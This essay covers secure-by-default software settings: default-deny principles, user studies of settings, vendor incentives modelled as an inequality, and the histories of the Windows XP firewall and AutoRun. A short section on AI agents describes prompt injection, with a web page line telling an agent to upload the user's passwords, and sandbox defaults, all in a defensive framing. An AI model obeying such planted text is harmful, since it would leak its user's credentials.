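# Secure-by-default software settings: why vendors adopt them, and what would lead AI agent platforms to do the same

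## What makes a default setting secure

A default setting is the configuration a software product has before anyone changes it. Some settings only affect how the product looks, but others determine whether it allows something risky, such as connections from strangers, database access without a password, or a document starting a program. The vendor chooses every default, often with convenience in mind, and many customers never review them. A product is secure by default when its unchanged configuration is the safe one, so that customers must deliberately change a setting to take more risk.

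Some word processors can run macros, which are small programs stored inside a document. Macros save office workers repetitive typing, but an attacker can write one that steals files. If the vendor ships the product with macros on, the attacker only needs the recipient to open a document. If macros are on with a warning, the recipient must also click past a message of a kind that people learn to dismiss. If macros are off but available, the attacker must talk the recipient through several steps to turn them on, or find a customer who already did so for a good reason. If the vendor has removed macros, the recipient cannot run one, and the attacker needs another way in.

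The program code can be almost identical in all of these versions except the last. A columnist in MSDN (2011), Microsoft's magazine for programmers, recalled a harmless example. When Microsoft got rid of Clippy, a cartoon assistant in Office that many users loathed, it did so with some publicity, but it had only changed the default state of one checkbox. Users could always have turned Clippy off, and for six more years they could turn it back on.

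A feature is opt-in when it stays off until the user or an administrator turns it on, and opt-out when it runs until somebody turns it off. Which is safer depends on the feature. Macros are safer as opt-in, while multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password at log-in, is safer as opt-out. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies abroad, asks vendors to turn on multifactor authentication by default for administrators.

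Vendors can also supply no default and make the customer choose. For passwords, CISA would accept either a unique strong password on each device or an installation that requires the administrator to set one. Some home routers handle wireless encryption similarly. In DShield's *Are Open SSIDs in decline?*, a network installer described a home unit that began its set-up with WPA2 encryption selected and requested a key. The owner could still create an open network, but only with extra effort.

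An override is the remaining way for a user or administrator to undo a secure default. Its effect on security depends largely on whether it covers one document or every document, and whether users can apply it or only administrators can. CISA wants products to make customers "acutely aware" that they raise their risk when they leave the safe configuration. It also says that, ideally, secure behaviour should be built into the product, with no setting to change. These two recommendations conflict slightly, since a customer who needs macros could not enable them in a product without the setting. CISA does allow for configuration where it is necessary.

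### Safe settings, sound code and hardening guides

Secure by default is easy to confuse with secure by design, which concerns how the vendor builds the product and, above all, how many flaws remain in the code when it ships. On its *Secure by Design* web page, CISA urges vendors to start at the design phase to reduce the number of exploitable flaws before release. CISA uses "secure by design" broadly and counts secure by default as one form of it.

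A vendor can write secure code without choosing secure default settings, and vice versa. A macro that steals files need not exploit any flaw, because the word processor is running it as the programmers intended, so flawless code would not help. Conversely, a program may have a serious bug in a component that hardly anyone uses. If that component is off by default, most customers are protected even before the vendor finds the bug. CISA concedes that products built to its principles will still have vulnerabilities, which is a good reason to care about what is switched on.

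Many vendors have instead published hardening guides, which list the changes a customer should make to secure a product after installing it. CISA objects that many organisations do not know the guides exist, that their IT staff have little time to apply them, and that attackers can use them to find the features left exposed. Hardening is also more difficult when a product has many settings. *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, by Xu, Jin and colleagues, describes system software with hundreds of configuration parameters and calls setting them well "daunting". The paper is concerned with reliability and performance, but an administrator who hardens such software faces the same parameters.

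CISA proposes loosening guides as an alternative to hardening guides. The product ships locked down, and the guide explains which restrictions a customer might lift and the risk of lifting each. CISA also asks vendors to shorten their hardening guides with every version by making the recommended settings the defaults. A long hardening guide is therefore a fair sign that a product is not secure by default.

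### Refusing what no rule allows

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight principles for designing mechanisms that control who may use what on a shared computer. One of them, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is "fail-safe defaults", meaning that the system denies access unless its rules allow it. Engineers now often call this default-deny.

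Their argument depends on what happens when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose a company wants only its four payroll clerks to read the salary file. With a permission list, the administrator enters four names. If she forgets one, that clerk cannot open the file and complains, and she corrects the list. With an exclusion list, she enters everyone who must stay out. If she forgets a contractor, he can read the salaries and nothing appears to be wrong. He may never try the file, and if he does, he has little reason to report that it opened. Errors in a permission list therefore tend to get noticed sooner than those in an exclusion list, which can remain for years.

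Saltzer and Schroeder add that the designers of any large system will give some objects too little thought. Default-deny keeps those objects closed, while an exclusion list leaves them open, along with every file created after the administrator last looked at the list.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle concerns what a mechanism does by default when no rule applies, whereas a vendor's default setting is how the product is configured when it ships. A vendor can follow the principle by building a default-deny firewall, which refuses every incoming connection that no rule permits, and still make the product insecure by default by shipping the firewall turned off.

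A similar choice arises when a protection cannot start, perhaps because the computer lacks a component it needs. A product fails open if it runs without the protection, and fails closed if it refuses to run. The argument about mistakes supports failing closed, because a user notices a program that will not start but may well overlook a missing safeguard.

Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that this reasoning assumes, without saying so, that people use the system to get information. If a request for more information fails, the person who made it is no worse off. Software that controls physical things is different, because refusing control can leave a machine doing something dangerous. His starkest example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which faulty sensors gave the anti-stall software wrong data and, in his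 interpretation, the pilots tried to take over but the software blocked the override. He also points out that a US government catalogue of security measures instructs organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed but doesn't explain how to choose.

Massacci's objection seems right for aircraft and heating systems, but it is much weaker against blocking macros, where a refusal wastes someone's afternoon at worst. It does suggest asking what harm a refusal would do for each kind of access. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from coming in but lets the people inside leave in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles only as warnings, and held that a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

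Losing an afternoon's work still matters to people, and they respond to it. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, psychological acceptability, requires an interface easy enough that users routinely apply the protection correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder also argue that users will make fewer mistakes if the mechanism matches their own picture of what they are trying to protect. A default that blocks a task the user considers legitimate fails on both counts. The user wants to finish the task, so the obvious remedy is to override the setting. If the only override turns off the whole protection, the user can lose all of it over one blocked spreadsheet, when an exception for that file would have given up far less.

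Saltzer and Schroeder considered safeguards that a user can deliberately bypass useful against accidents but of little value against a systematic attack. By that standard, a macro setting that any employee can reverse mostly prevents accidents, because an attacker can try to persuade the employee to reverse it. The setting gives stronger protection if only an administrator can change it.

### How many people leave the settings alone

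Default settings matter more because customers don't routinely review them. The best-known figure comes from *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011), in which Spool recalls an experiment his team ran in the early days of personal computing. They asked people to email in the file where Microsoft Word stored its settings, and several hundred did. The team used a program to compare each file with the original configuration and found that fewer than 5% of these users had changed any of the 150 or more settings.

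One of those settings was autosave, which was off by default in that version of Word, so nearly everyone in the sample worked without it. The users the team interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a reason. But Spool's contacts at Microsoft told him that a programmer had filled the settings file with zeroes as a placeholder, that zero meant off, and that nobody ever gave the programmer the real values.

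This was an informal study of volunteers, and Spool gives neither an exact sample size nor a date. Someone who can locate a configuration file and email it is probably more comfortable with settings than the average user, so the study, if anything, overstates how often users change them. The one exception he reports is that programmers and designers almost always changed their settings, often more than 40% of them. Given the overall figure, the sample cannot have included many of them.

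A more careful study seems at first to show the opposite. In *User Customization of a Word Processor*, Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996) recruited 101 people from the registration records of WordPerfect 6.0a, without telling them that the study was about customization. WordPerfect was a rival to Word then sold by Novell, where two of the researchers worked. After 28 days, the researchers collected the configuration files and found that 92% of participants had customized something, with an average of 9.1 changes each. Heavier users customized more.

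Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Page and colleagues included macros and toolbar buttons, and 77% of their participants had altered the main toolbar, which was easy to alter and always in view. On individual settings, their participants look much more like Spool's. Only 4% changed the menus and 15% the zoom level. WordPerfect saved a backup copy every ten minutes by default, and 63% kept that interval. Most of those who changed it chose more frequent backups.

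Together, the two studies support the conclusion that most people leave any particular setting where the vendor put it, and that the changes they do make are mostly to things they see and use every day. The MSDN columnist offered reasons that fit this: some users do not know they can change a setting, some do not know where to start, and the rest find it too much trouble or fear breaking an installation that works. A protective default should therefore last if it does not interrupt people's work. If it does, they are likely to look for a way to change it.

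Neither study measured security settings. The closest were autosave and backups, which protect against lost work rather than attackers. Both studies also looked at people using their own word processors, so the results may not apply to an administrator who configures a thousand machines at once.

### AI agents

The same questions now arise for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as running commands or editing files. An agent reads a great deal of text that its user did not write, and in a prompt injection it wrongly follows hostile text as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a line telling the agent to upload the user's passwords. A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, on the files and network a program can reach. It can put the passwords out of the agent's reach, though it does not stop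 the agent from following the planted line. A vendor can ship a sandbox on or off, with or without an override, and can have the agent either continue or stop if the sandbox fails. Many agents are tools for programmers, who almost always changed the settings in Spool's sample. But Page and colleagues found no link between job title and customization, so it is unclear how many programmers would leave a default sandbox on.

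## Why vendors ship permissive defaults

Most customers keep the settings they are given, so a vendor can protect nearly all of them by changing one value before release. Yet vendors have shipped many products with risky features switched on. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings do. On this view, a permissive default is often a sensible business decision because the vendor's incentives differ from those of its customers.

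### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose a vendor ships a product with a risky feature turned on, and an attacker uses it to break into a customer's accounts department. The customer pays for the clean-up, and its clients may lose their data or go without deliveries for a week. The vendor takes some support calls, perhaps gets some bad press, and keeps the licence fee. Economists call costs that one party's decision imposes on others externalities, and a vendor that considers only its own finances will give them little weight when it chooses a default.

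Anderson had earlier surveyed fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, banks in the United States had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. With only four countries compared, other differences between their banks could explain the result, but it suggests that who pays for a failure can matter more than how much anyone spends preventing it.

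Customers may also not care much about some of these losses. The economist Hal Varian, whom Anderson cites, pointed out that a computer owner might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect himself, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using his machine against Amazon or Microsoft. If a safer default mainly protects strangers, customers have little reason to ask for it, even if they fully understand it.

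The law rarely makes vendors pay for the losses. In *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, Musser (2025) explains that American tort law, which governs compensation for harm outside a contract, generally does not hold developers liable for economic losses caused by bad code. He describes two incidents that each cost about $10 billion and disrupted many businesses that did not use the software. In 2017, the Russian-sponsored NotPetya attack spread through a Ukrainian company's accounting software, and in 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled computers. Musser writes about flawed code, not settings, but a risky default in a widely used product could spread losses in a similar way.

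However, *2025 Ripples Across the Risk Surface* (Cyentia, 2025), a study of more than 1,500 incidents that spread from one firm to others, found that the firm at the centre still bears most of the total cost, although each firm affected downstream now loses about as much as it does. But the firm at the centre may well be a customer of the vendor whose product let the attacker in. The finding applies more directly to a vendor that runs its product as an online service, because the attacker then breaks into the vendor's own systems.

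### Buyers who cannot judge security

Customers bear losses of their own, and many would presumably pay more for a product that avoided them if they could recognise one. Akerlof (1970) explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* what happens when buyers can't tell good products from bad. His example was used cars, and a "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. In Anderson's simplified version, the market holds 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain for sale, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

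Akerlof's own model has a harsher result, in which no cars sell at all. He assumes that the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that owners value a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to sell. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. Buyers value that at 0.75 and refuse to pay 1. The same happens at every other price, because the average car on offer is always worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer.

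Suppose two vendors sell similar word processors and one of them blocks macros. If buyers cannot tell that it is safer, they will pay the same for either, and the careful vendor will earn nothing extra while getting complaints from people whose macros stopped working. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argue, in a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), that most users cannot distinguish good security from bad, so developers earn nothing by improving it. *Crumbling bridges*, a paper on the economics of software maintenance, adds that when software quality is hard to see, buyers also do best financially by spending as little as possible on security.

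The lemons argument fits default settings less well than it fits code, because anyone can open a menu and check whether macros are on, but a buyer cannot see a flaw in millions of lines of code. The buyer still has to know which of several hundred settings attackers care about, and a large company with a security department is much more likely to know this than a family or a small shop. Buyers also notice the inconvenience of a safe setting more easily than its benefits. A blocked macro annoys someone on the first morning, while the benefit of blocking it is an attack that never happens. Someone who spends a week each with a word processor that blocks macros and one that allows them may well prefer the less safe one.

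Independent testing could in principle supply the missing information, but Anderson was sceptical because of who pays the testers. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government evaluated products it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, so it has a reason to choose one that asks few questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and did not find the approach satisfactory in any of them, though disputed cases are not a representative sample. He also observed that corporate managers often buy products they know to be poor from big-name suppliers, because doing so is unlikely to get them fired.

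### The race for market share

People often want the software that others already use. A word processor is more useful when colleagues can open its files, and a popular operating system attracts programmers, whose applications then attract more users. Economists call these network effects. Anderson adds that the first copy of a program may cost millions while further copies cost almost nothing, and that customers find it expensive to switch to a competitor. One firm tends to dominate markets with these features, so a vendor has good reason to release early and deal with security afterwards. Anderson summarised the attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considered it perfectly rational in many of these markets.

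An operating system vendor needs to please programmers even more than users, and restrictive settings give programmers extra work. Anderson uses this to explain why Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security support. Compulsory security would have made the system less attractive to programmers, and users would have followed the applications elsewhere.

Once a vendor dominates its market, it can risk annoying programmers because they have no better alternative, but the permissive default may be no easier to change because many customers have built their work around it. For example, if an office suite blocks macros from its first version, few offices ever come to depend on them, but blocking them ten years later may break thousands of working spreadsheets and forms.

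### Charging extra for protection

A vendor may also leave a protection out of the basic product because it hopes to charge for it. Anderson borrows an explanation from the French economist Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1849 about railway companies that ran third-class carriages without roofs. A roof would have cost little, but the companies left it off to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third. Anderson observes that software firms often do something similar when they sell several versions of a program and disable features in the budget version.

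He was writing about features in general, but the same reasoning applies to security. If businesses will pay for a more expensive edition because it has stronger log-in checks or records who opened which file, a vendor that includes these features in every edition loses the revenue from those upgrades.

Vendors can be diligent about security that protects their own sales, even when customers haven't asked for it. Anderson repeats a chip supplier's account of printers that used cryptography to check for genuine toner cartridges, and quietly dropped from 1,200 to 300 dots per inch when they detected a competitor's.

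### The vendor's choice as an inequality

These pressures fit into a single inequality. A vendor that considers only its own accounts will switch a risky feature off by default when

N·q·d·L·s + R > N·f·c

The left side is what the vendor gains from the change, and the right side is what it loses. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
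| N | number of users | 1,000,000 |
| q | yearly chance that an attacker compromises a user through the feature | 0.5% |
| d | share of those compromises that the safer default prevents | 60% |
| L | loss per compromise | $2,000 |
| s | share of that loss that the vendor bears | 10% |
| R | fines avoided and sales gained | $0 |
| f | share of users who need the feature | 5% |
| c | vendor's cost per affected user | $40 |

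With the feature on by default, attackers use it to compromise 5,000 of the million users each year. The safer default would prevent 3,000 of these compromises and $6 million in losses. But 50,000 users need the feature, and they would cost the vendor $40 each, mostly for support, or $2 million in total. They would also lose time, which the vendor's inequality leaves out. If that time is worth $60 per user, it adds $3 million. Society would gain $6 million at a cost of $5 million, so the change is worth making. But the vendor leaves the feature on because it bears only a tenth of the losses and would spend $2 million to save $0.6 million.

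The externality makes s small. R stays near zero when buyers cannot judge security, and it is negative if the vendor would lose sales of a more expensive edition. The race for market share tends to raise f, because customers and programmers come to rely on whatever the vendor left open in early versions.

The vendor would change the default if any one of the following happened and everything else stayed the same. Its share of the losses could rise above one third, for instance because a court or regulator makes it pay. R could rise above $1.4 million, for instance because large customers refuse to buy the product with the feature on. Better tools or a staged change could bring the support cost below $12 per affected user. Finally, the share of users who need the feature could fall below 1.5%. If a substitute left only 1% needing the original, the change would cost the vendor $0.4 million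 and save it $0.6 million.

The remedies differ in how much they benefit society. Raising s to just over one third makes the vendor act, but the change still costs $5 million in total and leaves society only $1 million better off. With the substitute, the change costs the vendor and its users $1 million together, and society is $5 million better off, less the cost of building the substitute. Raising s to 100% could make the vendor too cautious. If it bore all the losses but none of its users' inconvenience, it would switch the feature off to prevent $3 million of losses, even though the change costs $5 million in total. In practice, annoyed users might buy something else, which would lower R and restrain the vendor somewhat.

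The number of users, N, appears on both sides, so it makes no difference when R is zero. Each user saves the vendor 60 cents and costs it $2. A fixed R, such as a flat fine, matters less to a larger vendor.

The calculation covers only one year. If the vendor in the example pays the support cost once, when it changes the default, but saves money every year, it recovers its $2 million in a little over three years. A settled company might accept that, but one racing a competitor for market share probably would not.

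### What security failures cost vendors

Whether real vendors resemble the one in the example depends largely on s and R. Researchers have mostly studied these indirectly, through share prices. Ottonello and Rizzo (2024), in *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?*, collected vulnerabilities that came to light between 2006 and 2023 in the products of 66 software companies, and matched them to those companies' listed American customers. They then measured how far share prices moved beyond what general market movements would predict.

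Ottonello and Rizzo found that a vendor's shares fell by 0.22% to 0.27% over the three days around the announcement of a vulnerability. Over the following quarter, they could no longer detect a statistically significant effect. Shares of the vendor's customers barely reacted in the first three days but did 0.6% to 0.8% worse over the next quarter, which Ottonello and Rizzo attribute to investors who were slow to work out which firms used the product. When an attacker exploited a vulnerability against a customer, the customer's shares fell by 1.08% to 1.28% in three days.

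In percentage terms, customers lose more than vendors, as the externality argument predicts. But these percentages are not enough to calculate s, because they apply to companies of very different sizes. A 0.25% fall in the value of a $100 billion company is $250 million, far more than the $2 million cost of the safer default in the example. A large vendor could therefore have a substantial financial reason to avoid vulnerabilities.

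The same reason may not apply to defaults. Ottonello and Rizzo studied flaws in code, which public lists record with a date and the vendor's name. A macro that runs as its programmers intended is not such a flaw, so investors may never see an announcement to react to. When an attacker abuses a permissive default, the vendor can also say, often truthfully, that the customer could have turned the feature off.

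Ottonello and Rizzo also found that a vulnerability leads to more attacks on customers when the vendor has a larger market share. The effect is about 50% larger for a vendor whose share is one standard deviation higher. They suggest that attackers gain more from a flaw that exposes many firms at once. This qualifies the earlier point that N makes no difference, because q seems to rise with a product's popularity. A default that was tolerable in a niche product can therefore become dangerous once the product is popular.

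Other studies look at firms that suffered a breach, regardless of who made their software. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 incident reports that 36 companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission under a 2023 disclosure rule. The companies' shares fell an average of 3.07% between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. Technology companies did no worse than others.

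Block did not subtract general market movements, so part of the average fall may be unrelated to the incidents. He also sorted companies by their value when he collected the data, not at the time of the incident, so companies whose shares had fallen since the incident could have been counted as small. The gap between small and large companies is probably too wide to be only an artefact. If it holds for software vendors, a large vendor can expect investors to forgive a breach of its own systems fairly quickly, and presumably to be at least as forgiving about a breach at a customer.

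Investors take some account of cyber risk. Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun found that a firm's exposure to it affects profits and share returns, shows up in option prices, and spreads from individual firms to whole sectors (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk*, 2026). They put the global cost at around $1 trillion a year, which they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate. But they measured the risk to firms exposed to attacks, and investors can price that risk accurately without the vendor who chose the settings bearing any of the cost.

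### Unknown risks and unsafe workarounds

The inequality assumes that the vendor knows its terms. The vendor may know f and c fairly well, since it can count support calls and ask customers which features they use. The chance of compromise q and the loss L are much harder to learn. Ottonello and Rizzo searched by hand for the cause of each attack on a listed American firm, but could link only some of the attacks to a particular vulnerability. Attacks on small businesses and households leave even less of a public record, and a victim may not know which feature let the attacker in.

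Uncertainty about q can change both which default is better for society and which one the vendor chooses. If q in the example is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the safer default prevents only $1.2 million of losses, and society should leave the feature on. If q is 2%, it prevents $24 million, and the vendor's tenth is $2.4 million, enough for it to make the change without outside pressure. A vendor that cannot tell which case applies faces a fairly certain cost and a very uncertain benefit. It may reasonably wait for better evidence, though unfortunately that evidence may be a wave of attacks.

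If neither the vendor nor the buyer knows how dangerous a default is, the vendor has nothing to disclose until somebody collects data on attacks. In Akerlof's market for lemons, by contrast, the seller knows the quality of the car and the buyer does not, so honest disclosure would help.

A default that is too strict can also push people into workarounds that are less safe than the feature the vendor switched off. Anderson describes a case in Windows NT, which, unlike Windows 95, had controls on what each program could access. Most applications ran with full administrator rights or required the user to enable dangerously powerful services, so the controls were often irrelevant and the programs had more power over the computer than they needed.

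Workarounds reduce d in the inequality, and bad ones can make it negative. Suppose the 50,000 users in the example who need the feature respond by turning off some broader protection, which raises their yearly chance of compromise by one percentage point. Attackers then compromise 500 more of them each year, at a cost of $1 million, which cancels society's entire net gain from the safer default. The vendor would bear only $100,000 of that cost, so it has little financial reason to find out whether users are doing this.

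## How Windows turned its firewall on and AutoRun off

Microsoft reversed two permissive defaults in versions of Windows that people were already using. In August 2004 it turned on the firewall in Windows XP, and in February 2011 it stopped XP and its successor, Vista, from automatically running programs on USB drives. Both changes broke things that customers and other companies relied on. Microsoft published infection counts from before and after the USB change, so we can estimate how much changing that one default reduced infections.

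### What a firewall does to a worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Some worms attack services, which are programs that wait for other computers to contact them over the network. Windows runs many services in the background, and most owners have never heard of them.

The Blaster worm of August 2003 attacked the service that handles remote procedure calls, which are requests from one computer for another to run something. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying error in mid-July, Bekker reported in *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*. On a computer without the fix, the worm could get in without the owner opening or clicking anything.

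An inbound firewall discards the worm's message before it reaches the faulty service, even though the service is still running. According to Microsoft's *How Windows Firewall Works*, incoming traffic gets through only if it answers a request the computer sent or if a rule allows it. The firewall therefore lets in a web page the user requested but blocks an unsolicited message from a stranger's computer.

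Windows XP had a firewall of this kind from its release in October 2001, but Microsoft later explained that it was off unless a set-up wizard turned it on for an internet connection. Other users had to turn it on separately for each network connection, on the last tab of a dialog box. eWeek's *Windows XP SP2* (2004) observed that many users never noticed it. People who turned it on could lose access to a shared printer unless they knew which ports (the numbered channels on which services receive traffic) to open by hand.

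### From Blaster to Service Pack 2

In the months before XP went on sale, the worms Code Red and Nimda attacked Microsoft's web server software. XP's firewall would have blocked only some of Nimda's routes, because the worm also spread through email and infected web pages, although eWeek lists it among the worms the firewall would have stopped. In January 2002, about three months after XP's release, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, made security the company's top priority in a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". Even so, Microsoft's *Desktop Client Configuration* confirms that the firewall stayed off in XP's first service pack, released that September.

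In response to Blaster, Microsoft decided within days to start shipping XP with the firewall on. Steven Lipner, its director of security strategy, told the New York Times about the change. He said that leaving the firewall off was "probably the right decision when we shipped XP" but that times had changed.

Code Red and Nimda had already spread widely in 2001, so Lipner's defence is weak if he meant that nobody could have foreseen the threat. It is stronger if he meant that turning the firewall on would have caused too much disruption, because the 2001 version made exceptions so difficult that turning it on for everyone would have broken many home networks. Both f and c in the vendor's inequality would therefore have been high. Microsoft seems to have reached a similar view, since *Security Makeover for ICF, Windows Server 2003* (Naraine, 2003) reported that by November 2003 the company was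 planning to rebuild the firewall as well as turn it on.

Russ Cooper, a longtime critic of Microsoft who ran a security mailing list, welcomed the announcement as the first time the company had changed the defaults of an existing product. That was a slight exaggeration, because XP's first service pack had already stopped the system from connecting automatically to unsecured wireless networks, according to *Windows XP Service Pack 2 with Advanced Security Technologies Review* (Thurrott, 2010), which was written before Service Pack 2 came out in 2004.

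Bekker also wrote that the firewall was fully enabled by default in Windows Server 2003, the version of Windows for servers, but Microsoft's documents contradict this. *Managing Resets, Startup, and Shutdown* describes the firewall as disabled by default on that system, and a separate Microsoft help text adds that only two editions of the original release included it. *Windows Firewall in Windows Server 2003 Service Pack 1* explains that even with the first service pack, the firewall turned on automatically only during a fresh installation, then turned off once the latest updates were installed. It stayed on if an administrator had already enabled it. The default probably differed from XP's because a server has to answer requests from other computers, and a firewall that refuses them all would stop it from working.

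Thurrott credits a different worm, Slammer, with persuading Microsoft to turn XP's second service pack from a routine collection of fixes into a security project. His dates don't quite fit, because Slammer spread in January 2003 and he says Microsoft was still planning the routine version that summer. He may have been thinking of Blaster. Sasser, another worm that attacked a listening service, spread in the spring of 2004, after the project had begun but before Microsoft had finished it.

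### What the service pack changed

Service Pack 2 replaced the old firewall with Windows Firewall and turned it on for every network connection, on both new and upgraded computers. It came on even if the computer already had another company's firewall, according to *Network Protection Technologies* (Andersen and Abella, 2004), part of Microsoft's guide to the service pack.

The new firewall also closed a gap at start-up, when the old one began filtering some time after the network connection came up and a worm could get in first. Windows Firewall applied a fixed rule from the start that allowed basic tasks such as obtaining a network address. If the main firewall service then failed to start, the fixed rule stayed in force and blocked all incoming connections. This is an example of failing closed, and its drawback was that an administrator could not repair the computer remotely and had to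 go to it in person.

Exceptions became much easier to make. Under the old firewall, a program that needed to receive connections had to open ports itself, which required administrator rights, and close them afterwards. If it crashed, the ports could stay open. Under the new one, an administrator added the program to a list, and Windows opened the ports it needed only while it was using them. When an unlisted program first tried to receive connections, Windows asked whether to unblock it, keep blocking it or decide later, but only an administrator could unblock it. For file and printer sharing, which the old firewall had blocked, Windows offered to create an exception that covered only the local network.

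Windows Firewall did not block outgoing traffic. Riley, a product manager, explains in *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* that Microsoft had tested outbound blocking on users and found that the extra questions confused most of them. Competing products such as ZoneAlarm did block unknown programs from sending traffic. Without outbound blocking, a computer that caught a worm by some other route, such as an email attachment, could still attack other computers, so Windows Firewall protected the computer's owner more than it protected other people.

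The service pack also disabled two services, Messenger (unrelated to Microsoft's chat program of a similar name) and Alerter, which relayed short notices between computers on a network. Both accepted incoming connections, and Andersen and Abella justify the change by noting that few people still used them. Turning off a service that hardly anyone needs is the least disruptive kind of secure default, although any program that relied on the notices had to start the service itself or find another way to reach the user.

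Companies could manage the firewall centrally through Group Policy, the system they used for other Windows settings. Administrators could set relaxed rules for laptops on the office network and strict rules for laptops anywhere else. Individuals could still turn the firewall off. A warning icon then turned red, but they could silence the warning too.

Microsoft had also wanted the service pack to turn on automatic updates by default. eWeek reported that this was illegal in some countries, so the installer made users choose whether to turn them on.

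### What it broke and what it delayed

Microsoft's own tools were among the first programs the firewall disrupted. Andersen and Abella list fifteen administration consoles that could fail to connect to a remote XP computer because the firewall blocked port 445. They give a command that reopens the port and warn that open ports can be a security risk. The Sasser worm had attacked through that port, so an administrator who ran the command on every machine gave up part of the firewall's protection to get the tools working again.

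Thurrott found that his computers with the service pack could no longer detect his print server, although they could with two rival firewalls. Some small businesses could not turn the new firewall on at all. *Dude, Where's My Firewall?* (2004) describes a visit to one client whose XP machines had this problem, and traces it to networks run by Windows Small Business Server 2003. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team and later part of CISA, recommended installing the service pack but advised people to back up important data first. Its alert, *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2*, pointed readers to a Microsoft list of programs that lost functionality.

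The work also delayed other products. According to Thurrott, Jim Allchin, the executive responsible for Windows, nearly halted development of Longhorn, the future Vista, so that its programmers could work on the service pack. The pack slipped from autumn 2003 to August 2004. The first trial version of Longhorn moved from late 2004 to February 2005, and the finished product was due in 2006 at the earliest. The service pack for Windows Server 2003 was also late. Microsoft earned much of its money from new versions of Windows, so these delays may well have cost it more than the support calls.

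### How much the firewall helped

The benefit is hard to quantify. Andersen and Abella claim that Blaster would have had far less impact if the firewall had been on by default, whether or not users had installed the fix. The way the worm spread makes this believable, but it is a judgement about something that did not happen, and they give no figure.

Microsoft's later statistics came from its Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free program that looks for common malware and ran on more than 600 million computers a month by 2011. In the first half of that year, Microsoft found that newer versions and service packs of Windows had consistently lower infection rates than older ones. This is consistent with Service Pack 2 having helped, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the firewall, because the pack made many other changes. Andersen and Abella (2004), in *Introduction*,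 the opening part of the same guide, write that Microsoft also rebuilt core components to resist memory attacks, isolated suspicious email attachments, restricted what web content could do in the browser and reduced the exposure of the remote procedure call service that Blaster had attacked. People who install service packs promptly are probably also more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference in infection rates.

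### AutoRun and the worms on USB drives

A firewall filters network traffic, but a worm can also travel on a USB drive. Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) describes AutoRun as a Windows feature that started some programs automatically when someone inserted a CD or other storage device. It saved people from having to find the installer on a new disc. But a worm could copy itself and a small instruction file to every USB drive that someone plugged into an infected computer, and AutoRun could then start the worm on the next computer the drive went into.

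Schouwenberg (2009), of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, reported a huge increase during 2008 in malware that spread through AutoRun. Before then, most of it was Chinese and targeted online games. The best-known AutoRun malware was Conficker, which infected millions of PCs through AutoRun and by other routes. In some cases Windows showed an AutoPlay menu before it ran anything. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, Conficker added an entry to this menu that looked like the usual option for opening the drive's folder but ran the worm when users picked it.

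In January 2009, US-CERT's *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly* warned that the documented settings for turning off AutoRun did not fully disable it. Microsoft's *Security Advisory* shows that the company's initial update made those settings work but left AutoRun on for anyone who had not changed them.

Microsoft then changed the default in stages. In April 2009 it announced that Windows 7, due later that year, would no longer offer to run programs from USB drives. It exempted CDs because, as Microsoft's *Changes in Windows to Meet Changes in Threat Landscape* (2009) explains, malware generally cannot copy itself onto a disc that is not writable. On 25 August, according to Microsoft (2009), it offered XP and Vista users the same change as an optional download, which few home users were likely to look for. In February 2011 Microsoft distributed the change through Windows Update.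 Sean (2011), in *News of AutoRun's Death Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post for the security company F-Secure, noted that his XP machine still listed it as optional. Microsoft later made it automatic.

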